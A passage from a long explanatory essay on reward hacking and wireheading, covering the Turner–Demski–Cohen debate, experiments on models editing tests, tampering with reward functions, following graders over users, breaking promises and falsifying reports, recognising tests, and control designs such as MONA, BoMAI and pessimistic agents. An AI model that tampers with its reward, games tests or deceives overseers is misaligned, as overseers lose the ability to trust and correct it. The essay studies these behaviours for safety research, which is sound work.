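Eliezer Yudkowsky describes the same difficulty as getting a machine to "look where I'm pointing, not at my finger". In the example of the teacher with the webcam, the label "strawberry" is the finger and the fruit is what the teacher is pointing at. More labelled examples won't correct a learner that is tracking the label, because every example includes the label.

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, wrote a series of posts about what he calls stable pointers to value. A pointer here is an indirect description of a goal, such as "whatever these people want". Designers need one if they cannot write the goal down. It is stable if an agent pursuing the goal as hard as it can does not exploit the description instead.

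Demski separates an easy problem of wireheading from a hard one. The easy problem is that a reward maximiser has a motive to seize its reward signal. Designers can remove that motive by giving the agent a utility function to maximise instead. The hard problem arises when that function refers to people whose values the agent has yet to learn. Instead of seizing a signal, the agent may then steer those people towards approving of what is easy to provide, as the drone did when it angled for the answer "home".

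He also doubts that training could penalise this mistake, because no other model will predict the feedback better than an accurate model of the process that delivers it. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, replied that this argument rests on a misunderstanding of what reward does to a system in training.

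## Whether trained neural networks pursue the reward or what it reports

Cohen's agent holds and tests hypotheses about where its reward comes from, but a neural network might contain no such hypotheses. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that people who expect trained networks to pursue their reward misunderstand what reward does in training. Abram Demski and Michael Cohen each gave reasons to expect the problem anyway, and experiments have since begun to provide relevant evidence.

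### What reward does to a network

Turner's argument applies most directly to policy gradient methods, a common way to train networks by reinforcement learning. The training program uses the reward to calculate how much to change the network, and it need not show the network the reward. In Turner's example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The press strengthens whatever computations led to the action, such as those for recognising trash and grasping it. It strengthens computations about reward only if they were among those that led to the action.

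A toy network with two motives, tidying and getting reward, shows how this works. Their strengths are w_T and w_R. Each motive also has an input x, which is 1 if the motive favours an action, −1 if it opposes the action and 0 if it is inactive. The probability of the action is

π = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = w_T·x_T + w_R·x_R

After an action that earns a reward r, a simple policy gradient rule changes each strength by

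Δw = r · x · (1 − π)

Suppose both strengths start at 0 and the robot considers only the trash, so x_T = 1 and x_R = 0. The first time it tidies and receives a reward of 1, w_T rises by 0.5 and w_R stays at 0. Further rewards will also leave w_R at 0 as long as the robot never thinks about reward.

Now suppose w_T has reached 5 when the robot finds out about the button. Pressing the button leaves the trash on the floor, so the tidying motive weighs against pressing it. The reward motive favours pressing it but still has no strength, so the robot presses with a probability of about 0.7%. Turner adds that an intelligent robot would avoid the button because it would foresee that pressing it would turn it into a robot that no longer tidies. He thinks people who care about their friends or their dogs avoid wireheading in the same way.

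But once the robot does press the button, the same rule quickly makes it more likely to press again. The first press lowers w_T and raises w_R by about 0.99 each. The probability of another press rises to about 5% after the first press, about 25% after the second and about 60% after the third. Turner accepts that early presses would have this effect and recommends keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee the consequences. Some textbook theorems guarantee that a learner will find the most rewarding policy, but they assume that it tries every action, and Turner points out that a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself.

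He has since withdrawn his 2022 assumption that a network would have learned nothing about reward early in training, when its motives form. A language model is trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before its reinforcement learning begins. In the toy network, x_R could then be 1 from the first step, and the two strengths would grow at the same rate.

### Whether feedback could correct the mistake

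Demski agreed with Turner that reinforcement learning does not by definition produce reward-seekers, but he worried that no feedback can penalise a network for becoming one. This is the earlier argument that no history can refute the message hypothesis, applied to the training program instead of the agent's own reasoning.

Turner objected that training makes rewarded actions more likely, whatever motives produced them, and does not select a network for how well its motives predict reward. This is a fair correction, but much of Demski's point still holds. Suppose a grader marks 5% of good work as bad and the network can tell which 5%. It can earn all the available reward by aiming at the grader's mark, but only 95% by aiming at good work, so training will favour aiming at the mark. If the grader never made a mistake, both aims would earn the same reward and training would favour neither.

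Turner answered that the order of events could still protect the original goal. If a network comes to care about making diamonds before it learns anything about its training, later updates may be too weak to change that goal. In the toy network, once w_T reaches 5, the robot tidies more than 99% of the time. A reward motive that appears at this point gains only 0.007 from each reward, about 1/75 of what it would have gained at the start. Turner also imagined an AI that cares about diamonds, discovers how its training works and sets its own learning rate to zero, after which no reward could alter it.

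Demski tentatively disagreed with this. As he understood the theory of large networks, training behaves almost as if all the hypotheses had been present from the beginning, so the order of the evidence matters little. He thought this might be truer of language models than of reinforcement learning. He did not rule out fixing some goals early, before the system can think about its training, but he had trouble imagining powerful tools for doing so.

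The toy network can't settle this, because its updates shrink for a reason that may matter less in a network with billions of parameters. But Turner's concession weakens his answer for language models. A language model has no period in which a goal could form undisturbed by knowledge of reward, unless its designers keep the subject out of its training data.

### Agents that have to find out what they are for

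Cohen answered in the Hear This Idea interview by proposing to do without the word "reward". In his example, an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about its goal. With enough options, the agent can interfere with that observation, whether or not anyone calls the observation a reward.

One of his interviewers described how this might happen even if no agent wants it at first. In the interviewer's example, a training program repeatedly selects the best performers from many versions of the game character Mario. Early versions just run and jump, but eventually the best ones watch the pixels that display the score and adjust their play to make it rise. Cohen agreed, and added that a Mario convinced that it should maximise the score would probably try to interfere with its view of the score.

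He also asked whether a system could collect far more reward than any person could without trying to get reward, and said he would need tremendous evidence to believe it. Turner replies to such arguments that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward in training. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training also selects agents that go to red objects. High reward in training is therefore compatible with many motives, just as an undisturbed history is compatible with both the referent and the message hypotheses.

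Cohen's argument gets stronger as the training tasks become more varied. Suppose a network trains equally often on a hundred kinds of task, one of which is solving mazes. A motive specific to mazes would be active in only one percent of training, while an interest in the score could help with every task. Turner acknowledged in 2022 that a broad range of tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward in this way, though he noted that other motives could also produce the rewarded behaviour.

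Turner and Cohen are partly discussing different systems. Turner accepts that AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, would seize its reward, but denies that real networks become more like AIXI as they improve. Cohen's argument requires an agent that works out its goal from observations while it acts. A network can do this even after training has ended, as a language model does when it reads a request, runs tests and revises its code. The model receives no reward at that stage, so the evidence it might interfere with is the test results.

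*Two notions of a goal* draws a related distinction between the states an agent aims to reach and the measure of success that shapes those aims. Once an agent's training has ended, it only pursues the aims it already has. An agent that keeps learning, as people do, pursues its aims while the measure of success continues to shape them. A lasting interest in that measure could be useful to either agent, but only the one that is still learning can acquire such an interest from its rewards.

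### The comparison with evolution

Evolution selects for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly, success at passing on one's genes, including through relatives. Few people think about this when making decisions, and many use contraception. Turner uses this as a counterexample to the claim that selecting for something produces agents that aim at it.

When an interviewer raised the comparison with evolution, Cohen replied that people do fairly well at spreading their genes and are still evolving. He described evolution as a slow and rather dumb process. He would expect more people to aim explicitly at fitness after many more generations, unless something irreversible happens first. He expects future training algorithms to discard less successful policies much faster.

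Training algorithms can also use simulation, which evolution cannot. Evolution selects among dispositions only through their effects on real people's lives, and sperm banks are too recent for it to have adapted people to them. A training program that contains a model of the world can simulate situations that have never occurred, evaluate a policy in them and adjust the policy in advance. An aim that matched reward only in familiar circumstances would be less likely to survive such training.

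Cohen's reply gives reasons to expect a different result from AI training, but it does not support the general inference, which is all that Turner's example disputes. The comparison with evolution also leaves out the most important feature here, because animals never receive a number that reports their fitness and so have no message to confuse with the referent.

The brain's reward system is a closer parallel than evolution, since it shapes people's aims during their lives. *Two notions of a goal* also plays down the evolutionary comparison, because people are born with very few aims and learn the rest from feedback. The evidence from this parallel is mixed. Most people do not spend their lives pursuing pleasure as directly as they can, but some become addicted to drugs, and Turner accepts that some people value reward for its own sake. The rats with electrodes in their brains are less informative,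 because both sides could have predicted what they would do when the button was within easy reach and they couldn't foresee its effect on them.

### Two things that people call reward hacking

Programmers and researchers use "reward hacking" for almost any case in which a system gets a high score in a way nobody wanted. The term covers both exploiting a flawed test and pursuing the reward signal itself, without distinguishing them. Suppose a language model has to write a program and is rewarded for the share of automatic tests the program passes.

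| What the model does | What happens in the reward channel | What it suggests about the model's aim |
|---|---|---|
| Writes code that works only for the inputs in the tests | The channel correctly counts the passed tests | It exploits a flawed test, like the boat in the lagoon |
| Edits the tests so that they always pass | The channel counts the results of altered tests | It tampers, but may aim only at passing tests |
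| Overwrites the stored reward | The channel carries a number unrelated to any test | It pursues the message at the end of the channel |
| Follows the grader's taste against the user's request | The channel works as designed | It pursues the grader's judgement, without tampering |

Turner thinks what people had observed by 2025 was basically the exploitation of flawed tests, and says his argument was never about that. The second row shows that the boundary can be hard to draw. Similarly, a model that has to make a program run quickly could set the timer to return zero. This is tampering by Everitt and colleagues' definition, because the timer feeds information to the reward function, as the camera does in Cohen's example. But a model could do it simply because it had learned to make the displayed time small.

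A system's behavior also doesn't reliably show why it behaves that way. A model can edit tests out of a habit that training happened to strengthen, without pursuing reward. A model that does pursue reward may leave the tests alone because it predicts that someone will check.

### From the coin to the reward function

The best-known early experiments concerned goal misgeneralisation, the problem in Cohen's example of the star that was always on the right. Lauro Langosco and colleagues published one in 2022, in which an agent earned reward for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video game level. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recount in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that the agent learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin. Rohin Shah and colleagues also discussed goal misgeneralisation in 2022.

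This experiment supports Turner's claim that reward can strengthen something other than the pursuit of reward. It provides little evidence about whether agents pursue the message or its referent, because the coin and the right-hand end of the level are both features of the game. An agent that had learned to pursue the reward signal would have gone for the coin wherever it was, since the coin produced the signal.

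In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested tampering directly by trying to lead a Claude model, in gradual steps, to modify its own reward function. The model did so in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. Of the older experiments, this one comes closest to separating the message from a flawed test, because rewriting the reward function changes the number without improving the work by any standard.

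Turner counts the low rate in favour of his view. It is evidence that this training did not create a strong drive to take control of the reward signal, but it doesn't show that the model pursued what the reward reported. The model might not have noticed the opportunity, or it might have learned elsewhere that editing such files is wrong. The experiment also can't show how often the model chose ordinary actions because it expected them to earn reward, since those actions would have looked the same whatever the reason.

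Later work has moved towards that second question. Researchers have looked for models that reason about their graders and studied whether this reasoning changes what the models do.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader, the automatic process that scores its answers, and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker and a model that serves the developers behave the same way, as in the example of the box and the camera. The researchers distinguished the two by changing what the model believed.

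A capable model might disbelieve a prompt that states the grader's preferences, or suspect a test. When the researchers tried such a prompt, GPT-5.5 recognised a contrast between grader and user as a test and wrote its code the way users supposedly liked it. So they trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and textbooks, that took the new belief for granted. The documents described what various people and programs preferred, but never showed an AI acting on those preferences, because the model could have simply copied that behaviour.

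Their first version of the method, which changed beliefs about one party at a time, failed. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that European law required a certain coding style. The model inferred that the leadership would want to comply with the law, and adopted the style. A model that learned about a grader's taste might likewise infer that users shared it.

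The final version therefore sets two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and the leadership double ones, while another copy learns the reverse. Let R be the rate at which a copy uses single quotation marks. The measure is

Δ = logit R(grader prefers single) − logit R(grader prefers double), where logit R = ln[R / (1 − R)]

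A positive value means the model follows the grader. Log-odds keep the measure sensitive to changes when a style is already very common or very rare.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. The method identified the right party in most cases. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attributed this to weak training and to the original model's existing lean towards the grader. Whatever the cause, changes between versions of a model are more reliable evidence than the absolute size of any one gap.

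They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, from the reinforcement learning that produced OpenAI's o3, none of which had received safety training. They trained 36 altered copies of each checkpoint to cover every pair of four parties, three features of coding style and both directions. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models' preference for the grader over each other party grew during reinforcement learning. Their preferences among the other parties changed comparatively little.

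That contrast makes some other explanations less likely. If later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents, the gaps between users and leadership should have grown too. But the evidence for the rise was mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks.

Few people care about quotation marks, so the researchers repeated the test using honesty instead. To finish a coding task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a certain tool, and then use it anyway.

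| Checkpoint | Broken promises if the grader rewards finishing and the leadership wants honesty | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The model's belief that the grader rewarded finishing multiplied its odds of breaking a promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. The pattern was the same in a second task, where the model could falsify a report to a regulator.

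The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents as the 87% measured afterwards, so the belief that the grader rewarded finishing barely changed its behaviour. The belief that the grader rewarded honesty had a much larger effect, making the model keep its word even though it also believed that the leadership wanted the task finished. The result still suggests that the model's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader rewarded.

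This experiment rules out the explanation that the model is exploiting a flawed test, at least for coding style. A model that switches to single quotation marks is using the style it predicts the grader will favour. The experiment therefore separates the developers' intention from the grader's judgement, and the late checkpoints often followed the grader's judgement.

The evidence from Højmark and colleagues doesn't show which link of the reward channel the model cares about. Like the sheet of paper in front of the camera, it distinguishes the first link from the later ones but not the later ones from each other, because the model never had the chance to obtain a high score that the grader would not have given. Højmark and colleagues also don't distinguish between wanting approval for its own sake and wanting it as a means, for example to avoid modification. Their evidence comes from one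 training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks.

### Models trained to cheat

If reward hacking were only a collection of tricks, learning them would give a model no particular reason to follow a grader's stylistic preferences, such as which quotation marks to use. Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, supplied two models that had learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues measured how far each model's choice between two ways of building a list in code followed the grader's supposed preference.

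| Model | Average shift towards the grader before training to cheat | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 percentage points | 86 percentage points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 percentage points | 15 percentage points |

The invented documents never mentioned the tricks, so the models seem to have learned something more general. The effect was much smaller in Kimi K2.5, though documents about OpenAI's leadership and graders may be less relevant to a model from another company. Redwood had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned reward-seeking faster.

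This is some evidence for Demski's concern. Training had rewarded the models only for passing tests, which they could do by cheating, and at least one of them became far more responsive to graders in general. It also shows that learning to exploit a flawed test can lead a model to pursue a grader's judgement, even though the two are different.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic had already found in November 2025 that reward hacking in production training, the kind companies use for their products, can have wider effects. According to Højmark and colleagues' summary, training on overt hacking made models misbehave more on prompts unlike those in training. They suggest that the models came to treat the grader's approval as a target distinct from doing the task.

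In that study, the model earned reward by exploiting flawed tests, so the study doesn't by itself show that the model desired the reward signal. A partial remedy called inoculation prompting narrows the gap between what the developers ask for during training and what the training rewards, and it reduces the later misbehaviour. This effect would be hard to explain if a network learned only which actions bring reward. The model's interpretation of what its developers want seems to affect what it learns from a reward, which fits Turner's emphasis on the thoughts that accompany a rewarded action.

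### Thinking about the grader

Some models reason about their graders without prompting. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) call this *metagaming* and define it as reasoning about feedback or oversight that goes outside the task's scenario. They found that it increased during part of o3's capabilities training, in games and in tests of ability and alignment.

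Such reasoning is relevant to Turner's original claim because a reward could strengthen a model's thoughts about its grader. But it is weak evidence about the model's motives. A student who wonders what the examiner is looking for may care about the subject, the grade or both. Schoen and Nitishinskaya call metagaming useful in many settings and harmless in itself, and accept that it may be hard to tell whether a model values approval as an end or as a means. A critical essay, *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, disputes their interpretation of the transcripts and quotes their statement that successful reward hacking remained very rare during the period they studied.

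Safety training may reduce this tendency or hide it. In *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, the released version of o3 scored lower than two of its earlier checkpoints. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also saw reasoning about reward increase again when safety-trained models received more capabilities training, though they did not study this in depth.

A model can also take its grader into account without writing about it. Højmark and colleagues cite findings from Anthropic's reports on its models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness that the model had not put into words, although the prompt had not mentioned grading. Claude Fable 5 represented easy-to-hack environments differently from hard-to-hack ones, and the difference grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's representation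 of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

The last of these results is the most informative about the mechanism. It suggests that the representation of the grader helped the model earn reward, which counts against the idea that networks hold no beliefs about where reward comes from. But a representation can help a model earn reward without representing the model's goal. A driver's beliefs about speed cameras affect how fast they drive, even if the purpose of the trip is to visit a friend.

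### Searching for the scorer

METR, which evaluates AI models, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. According to Højmark and colleagues, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

In the tests for reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues designed, early and late checkpoints of o3 also looked for the grader itself in up to a third of samples, for example by opening a grading script.

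Both cases resemble the step in Cohen's argument where an agent investigates its reward channel because the information is worth having. Neither shows whether the agent is pursuing the message or exploiting a flawed test. An agent that wants to exploit a weak scorer needs to know how it works, and so does an agent that wants to control the score directly. Even an agent that wants to do the task may want to know what the scorer counts as doing it. Telling these agents apart would require seeing what they did once they understood the scorer and could get a high score without doing the task.

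Turner has proposed a test along these lines. He would accept that training had produced a reward optimiser if a published result showed a system that met three conditions:

- Given a clear choice, it prefers a higher reward signal without the completed task to the completed task without the higher signal, more than 70% of the time and in varied settings.
- This preference comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, and not from instructions or examples that told the system to maximise reward.
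- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by altering stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

He predicts that this will not happen spontaneously, though he considers it more likely than he did in 2022. None of the results above meets all three conditions. The late o3 checkpoint that broke its promise finished its coding task and did not tamper with the grader. In another of the researchers' tests, the user asked for an odd number, but a note in the prompt indicated that the grader would reward an even one. In the published transcript, which the researchers chose for its clarity, a late checkpoint gave an even number. It obtained the reward without completing the task, but it did not interfere with the signal either.

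A system could also fail Turner's test and still care about its reward. If it plans ahead, as Cohen's agent does, it will leave the signal alone wherever it expects people to notice tampering and shut it down. This is a practical concern, because some models recognised the researchers' prompts as tests. More training may not help, because a model that correctly anticipates what the grader will reward will score well on any new case the developers add. In earlier work on o3, Bronson Schoen and colleagues found that alignment training carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

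## Designs that limit the harm when the question stays open

Designers may never find out whether an agent has adopted the message hypothesis, so several proposals change how the agent chooses actions without changing its beliefs. Each violates at least one of the six assumptions behind the 2022 argument. On the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen says that looking for agents that violate these assumptions is the most promising way to find new ideas in AI safety.

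| Design | How the agent chooses | Assumption that no longer holds |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | Maximises reward over the next few steps | Tests are cheap compared with the reward at stake |
| Sealed room | Maximises reward until its operator leaves | Some available action secures lasting control |
| Pessimism | Takes the plan with the best worst case | The agent plans rationally under uncertainty |
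| Quantilisation | Picks at random among good options | The agent plans rationally under uncertainty |
| Imitation | Does what a person would probably do | The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from |

### Looking only a few steps ahead

An agent with a short horizon has little time to earn back the reward it gives up to run a test. With the stakes used earlier, an agent that counts only its next five rewards could gain no more from controlling the channel than it would lose by testing, even if it strongly suspected that the message hypothesis was right. Gaining lasting control would usually take far longer than getting a test result. Cohen finds it hard to imagine that an agent concerned only with the next hour would try to take over the world.

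Such an agent can still learn from its whole history. It can use thousands of earlier episodes to predict what its actions will do, while ignoring any reward that comes after the current episode ends.

But the agent may be able to change when the episode ends. Suppose an episode lasts 60 steps, until a timer sends a signal, and honest work earns 0.8 a step, or 48 in total. If the agent could disable the timer by giving up 20 steps of work, it would earn more in total once the episode had lasted more than 80 steps. It would also have a long future to plan for, so the earlier reasons to secure the reward channel would all apply again. Cohen concludes that designers should ask how long the agent would need to disable the timer, rather than how long it would need to conquer the world. One remedy is an objective that gives no weight to rewards after a fixed number of steps, so that the agent gains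 nothing by extending the episode.

A short horizon makes an agent useless for work whose benefits come late, unless someone rewards the early steps. It also doesn't prevent quick tampering, since an agent already holding a sheet of paper can cover the camera in a single step.

### Leaving the foresight to a supervisor

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tried to make a short-sighted agent useful for long tasks. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In each state s, the agent takes the action a with the highest

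r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the supervisor's judgement of how much the action improves the agent's later prospects. The supervisor makes this judgement without seeing how things turn out.

In the box and camera example, suppose the display reads 0.64 and the agent can either work or hold up a sheet of paper with a 1 on it. If the supervisor gives work an approval of 0.5 and covering the camera 0, work scores 0.64 + 0.5 = 1.14 and the paper scores 1 + 0 = 1, so the agent works. If the supervisor fails to see what is wrong with the paper and approves of both equally, the agent holds up the paper. But if the agent first has to fetch the paper from another room, it has no reason to go unless the supervisor approves of the trip, because fetching the paper brings no immediate reward and the agent does not count later rewards.

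Farquhar and colleagues call the first case single-step reward hacking and the second multi-step, and their method, MONA, addresses only the second. They proved that a MONA agent has an incentive to control its present state and its two present rewards, but no later state or reward. An ordinary agent also has an incentive to control later states and rewards.

They compared the two kinds of training in three settings, with the same rewards in each.

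- A language model wrote ten tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for tests that were correct, whether or not they covered the whole task. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. With MONA, it earned less observed reward but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.
- A language model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary, for example by describing an English applicant's finances more sceptically than a Welsh applicant's identical ones. With MONA, it did not.
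- An agent on a grid earned 1 for each block it pushed into a hole. A camera watched the hole and ended the episode when it saw a block go in. Agents with a long enough horizon learned to block the camera's view and push in both blocks. The MONA agent pushed in one.

The third setting is a small version of Cohen's broken clock, because the camera supplied the signal that ended the episode. The result is less impressive than it sounds, because in the main version the approval came from a policy that already did the task properly. The experiment therefore shows that a short-sighted agent will follow good advice, but doesn't show that good advice is easy to give. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave good results without tampering.

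MONA's protection depends on keeping results out of the supervisor's approval. In the loan setting, the researchers also tried basing approval on what a fixed copy of the model decided after reading the summary. The agent soon learned to hide the nationality again, this time to influence the copy. If a supervisor waited for the real outcome and passed it back as approval, MONA would become ordinary reinforcement learning.

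MONA's drawback is that the agent learns only long-term strategies that its supervisor can appreciate in advance. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have produced it. However, they prove that if approval equals the reward an expert would expect to earn from that point on, the agent will do at least as well as the expert. In early 2025, they considered MONA unnecessary for then-current systems and recommended better monitoring first.

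Single-step tampering limits how powerful a MONA agent can safely be. Designers must make each step small enough that the agent can't do unacceptable harm in one step, and nobody knows how small that is for a very capable agent. MONA also removes only an incentive that training would otherwise create. A model that already cares about its grader, as some checkpoints of o3 seemed to, might still carry out a plan that spans several steps.

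### An agent sealed in with its operator

Cohen and colleagues' sealed-room agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), combines a short horizon with a physical barrier. The operator asks it questions and rewards its answers. The episode ends when the operator opens the door to leave. At the start of each episode, the agent picks the world model it considers most probable and maximises the reward this model predicts for the episode.

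The agent can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, and by then it has received all its rewards for the episode, so power outside the room is no use to it. In the older design, only the AI is in a box, and it could persuade someone outside to act for it while the episode was still running. Cohen suggests limiting the agent's actions to text on a screen and ending the episode early if any detector picks up a possible information leak.

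The barrier would not be enough if the agent had the wrong world model. Suppose it held the message hypothesis about the computer's memory, which cannot be ruled out by a history in which no one has tampered with that memory. It could then gain by persuading the operator to go out and have someone overwrite the record.

Cohen and colleagues deal with such models through the prior, which gives a model less weight the more memory it needs to make its predictions. (This differs from a simplicity prior, because a short program can use a lot of memory.) Their argument that the penalty works has three steps:

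1. With enough data, the agent's most probable model predicts what the agent sees very accurately.
2. With a harsh enough penalty, this model will eventually use no more memory than a perfectly accurate one. If the prior makes the perfect model c times as probable as all larger models together, the chance that larger models keep regaining the lead is less than 1/c. With c at a million, that is less than one in a million.
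3. Any accurate model in which events outside the room affect the reward needs more memory than the perfect model.

The agent will therefore eventually plan with a model that gives it no reason to care about the outside world, with a probability that approaches 1 as the penalty gets harsher. It also learns to earn at least as much reward as a human mentor, who takes over for some episodes so the agent can learn from them.

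The third step is an assumption. The paper supports it with evidence from a public leaderboard of learning agents, where the better ones used more memory in larger environments. This supports the general idea that modelling more of the world takes more memory. But the perfect model must already predict an operator who knows a great deal about the outside world and talks about it, so a model in which outside events matter might need only slightly more memory. A small difference would require a very harsh penalty, which would also delay the agent's acceptance of accurate models that need a lot of memory.

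The guarantee also sets no limit on how long "eventually" can be. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues have only an informal argument. They expect the agent to learn quickly that it gets no more reward once the door opens, especially if its mentor demonstrates this, and well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This seems likely, but an agent trained on large amounts of text would know about the outside world from the start.

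The barrier makes the agent much less useful, because all its work has to pass through the operator's understanding. The agent also aims to be convincing, which requires being correct only if the operator can tell when it is wrong. Cohen and colleagues accept that it may deceive people, and suggest sending in a team that asks for the best argument against each proposal. They think designers can risk experimenting with such methods because a failure would not be catastrophic. They take blackmail more seriously, since the agent could threaten to cause damage outside and would have no reason to prevent it. They answer that the operator could defeat any such threat by leaving and doing nothing. This works for threats the operator recognises, but not for advice with harmful side effects, which an agent indifferent to the outside world would not try to avoid.

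BoMAI is a theoretical construction that no computer could run. Ending the agent's concern when the operator leaves does not depend on the rest of the design, but a practical version would need its own argument about what the agent comes to believe.

### Judging each plan by the worst plausible model

A pessimistic agent can work in the open and plan far ahead. Cohen and Marcus Hutter developed one in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, which Cohen describes on Hear This Idea. The agent keeps every world model that remains reasonably plausible given its history. It values each plan by whichever of these models predicts the least reward for it, and then takes the plan with the highest value. In symbols, it picks the plan π that maximises

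min V(π, m) over all models m in the plausible set

where V(π, m) is the reward that model m predicts for the plan.

Suppose honest work earns 0.8 per step under both the referent and message hypotheses, while permanently covering the camera earns 1.0 under the message hypothesis and 0.1 under the referent hypothesis. After a stray sheet of paper has moved the odds to 1,100 to 1 in favor of the message hypothesis, an ordinary agent values covering the camera at almost 1.0. A pessimistic agent that keeps every model at least a millionth as probable as the best one still includes the referent hypothesis, so it values covering the camera at 0.1 and continues the honest work.

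A second stray sheet would bring the odds to about 11 million to 1, and the agent would no longer consider the referent hypothesis. Other models could still keep it from tampering with the camera, such as one in which reward follows the picture but drops to zero forever if the agent deliberately interferes with the camera. Since the agent has never done so, its history contains no evidence against this model. If the extra clause takes 10 bits, a simplicity prior makes the model about a thousandth as probable as the plain message hypothesis, well within the agent's limit. The same model also keeps the agent from running the test with the sheet of paper, because a pessimistic agent treats as a possible disaster what an ordinary agent would treat as a chance to learn.

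Useful new actions can look like possible disasters. When every plan looks bad, the agent asks a human mentor to act for it. If the mentor tries something and no disaster follows, the agent gives less weight to the models that predicted one and may do the same thing later. Cohen says this lets the agent eventually collect at least as much reward as the mentor. He expects the agent to do better than people, because an agent that has seen many ordinary human actions can be fairly sure how slightly different ones will turn out.

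The agent's safety depends on how many models it keeps. If it keeps too few, it behaves like an ordinary reward maximiser, and if it keeps too many, it never stops asking for help. No experiment can safely establish the right number for an agent that might take over the world. The mentor's behaviour also affects safety, because if the mentor covers the camera to clean the lens and nothing bad happens, the agent may discard some of the models that kept it away from the camera.

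A practical version already exists for a related purpose. RAMBO, by Marc Rigter, Bruno Lacerda and Nick Hawes, trains one neural network to maximise reward and another, which models the environment, to minimise it while still fitting the past data well. They tested it on offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data. Pessimism helps there because an agent can easily overrate actions that the data do not cover. Cohen thinks a larger version could plausibly be both safe and superhuman, but the tests he describes measured the agent's performance, not whether it interfered with its reward channel.

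### Choosing at random among good options

Jessica Taylor's quantilising agent gives up some reward to avoid whatever is wrong with the highest rewards. In the version that Everitt and colleagues studied, the agent first visits every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ and stays there.

A worst-case guarantee follows from the assumptions they had used for the ten rooms. Suppose at most q of n states are corrupt and good states are common enough that at least (1 − δ)n states pass the threshold. The chance of picking a corrupt state is then at most q/((1 − δ)n). Even if corrupt states are worth nothing, the agent's expected true reward per step is at least

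δ · (1 − q/((1 − δ)n))

This is highest when δ = 1 − √(q/n), which limits the average regret to

1 − (1 − √(q/n))²

If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the regret is at most about 0.06. For the ten rooms with two false readings, the limit is about 0.69, which is poor but still better than the 0.9 an agent risks if it always settles on one favourite room.

Randomness helps only because the agent's search for high readings leads it to the false ones. If false readings were scattered by chance, choosing at random would not help. The agent also has to randomise over states instead of actions. If one action leads to an uncorrupted state and a hundred lead to the same corrupt state, an agent that picks actions at random will nearly always end up in the corrupt one.

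Everitt and colleagues tested quantilising agents on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. One, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9, and the others were worth 0.1. They compared these agents with Q-learning, a standard method that here nearly always took the action with the highest estimated value, and with softmax, which chooses actions with higher estimated values more often. They measured the average true reward after a million steps, over 100 runs.

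| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

An agent that chose evenly among the false tile and the goal tiles would average 0.45 with one goal tile, 0.60 with two and 0.72 with four. The quantilising agents come close to this with two or four goal tiles, but with one goal tile, those using the two higher thresholds do much worse. Results also vary a lot between runs, because a run that settles on the false tile earns almost nothing.

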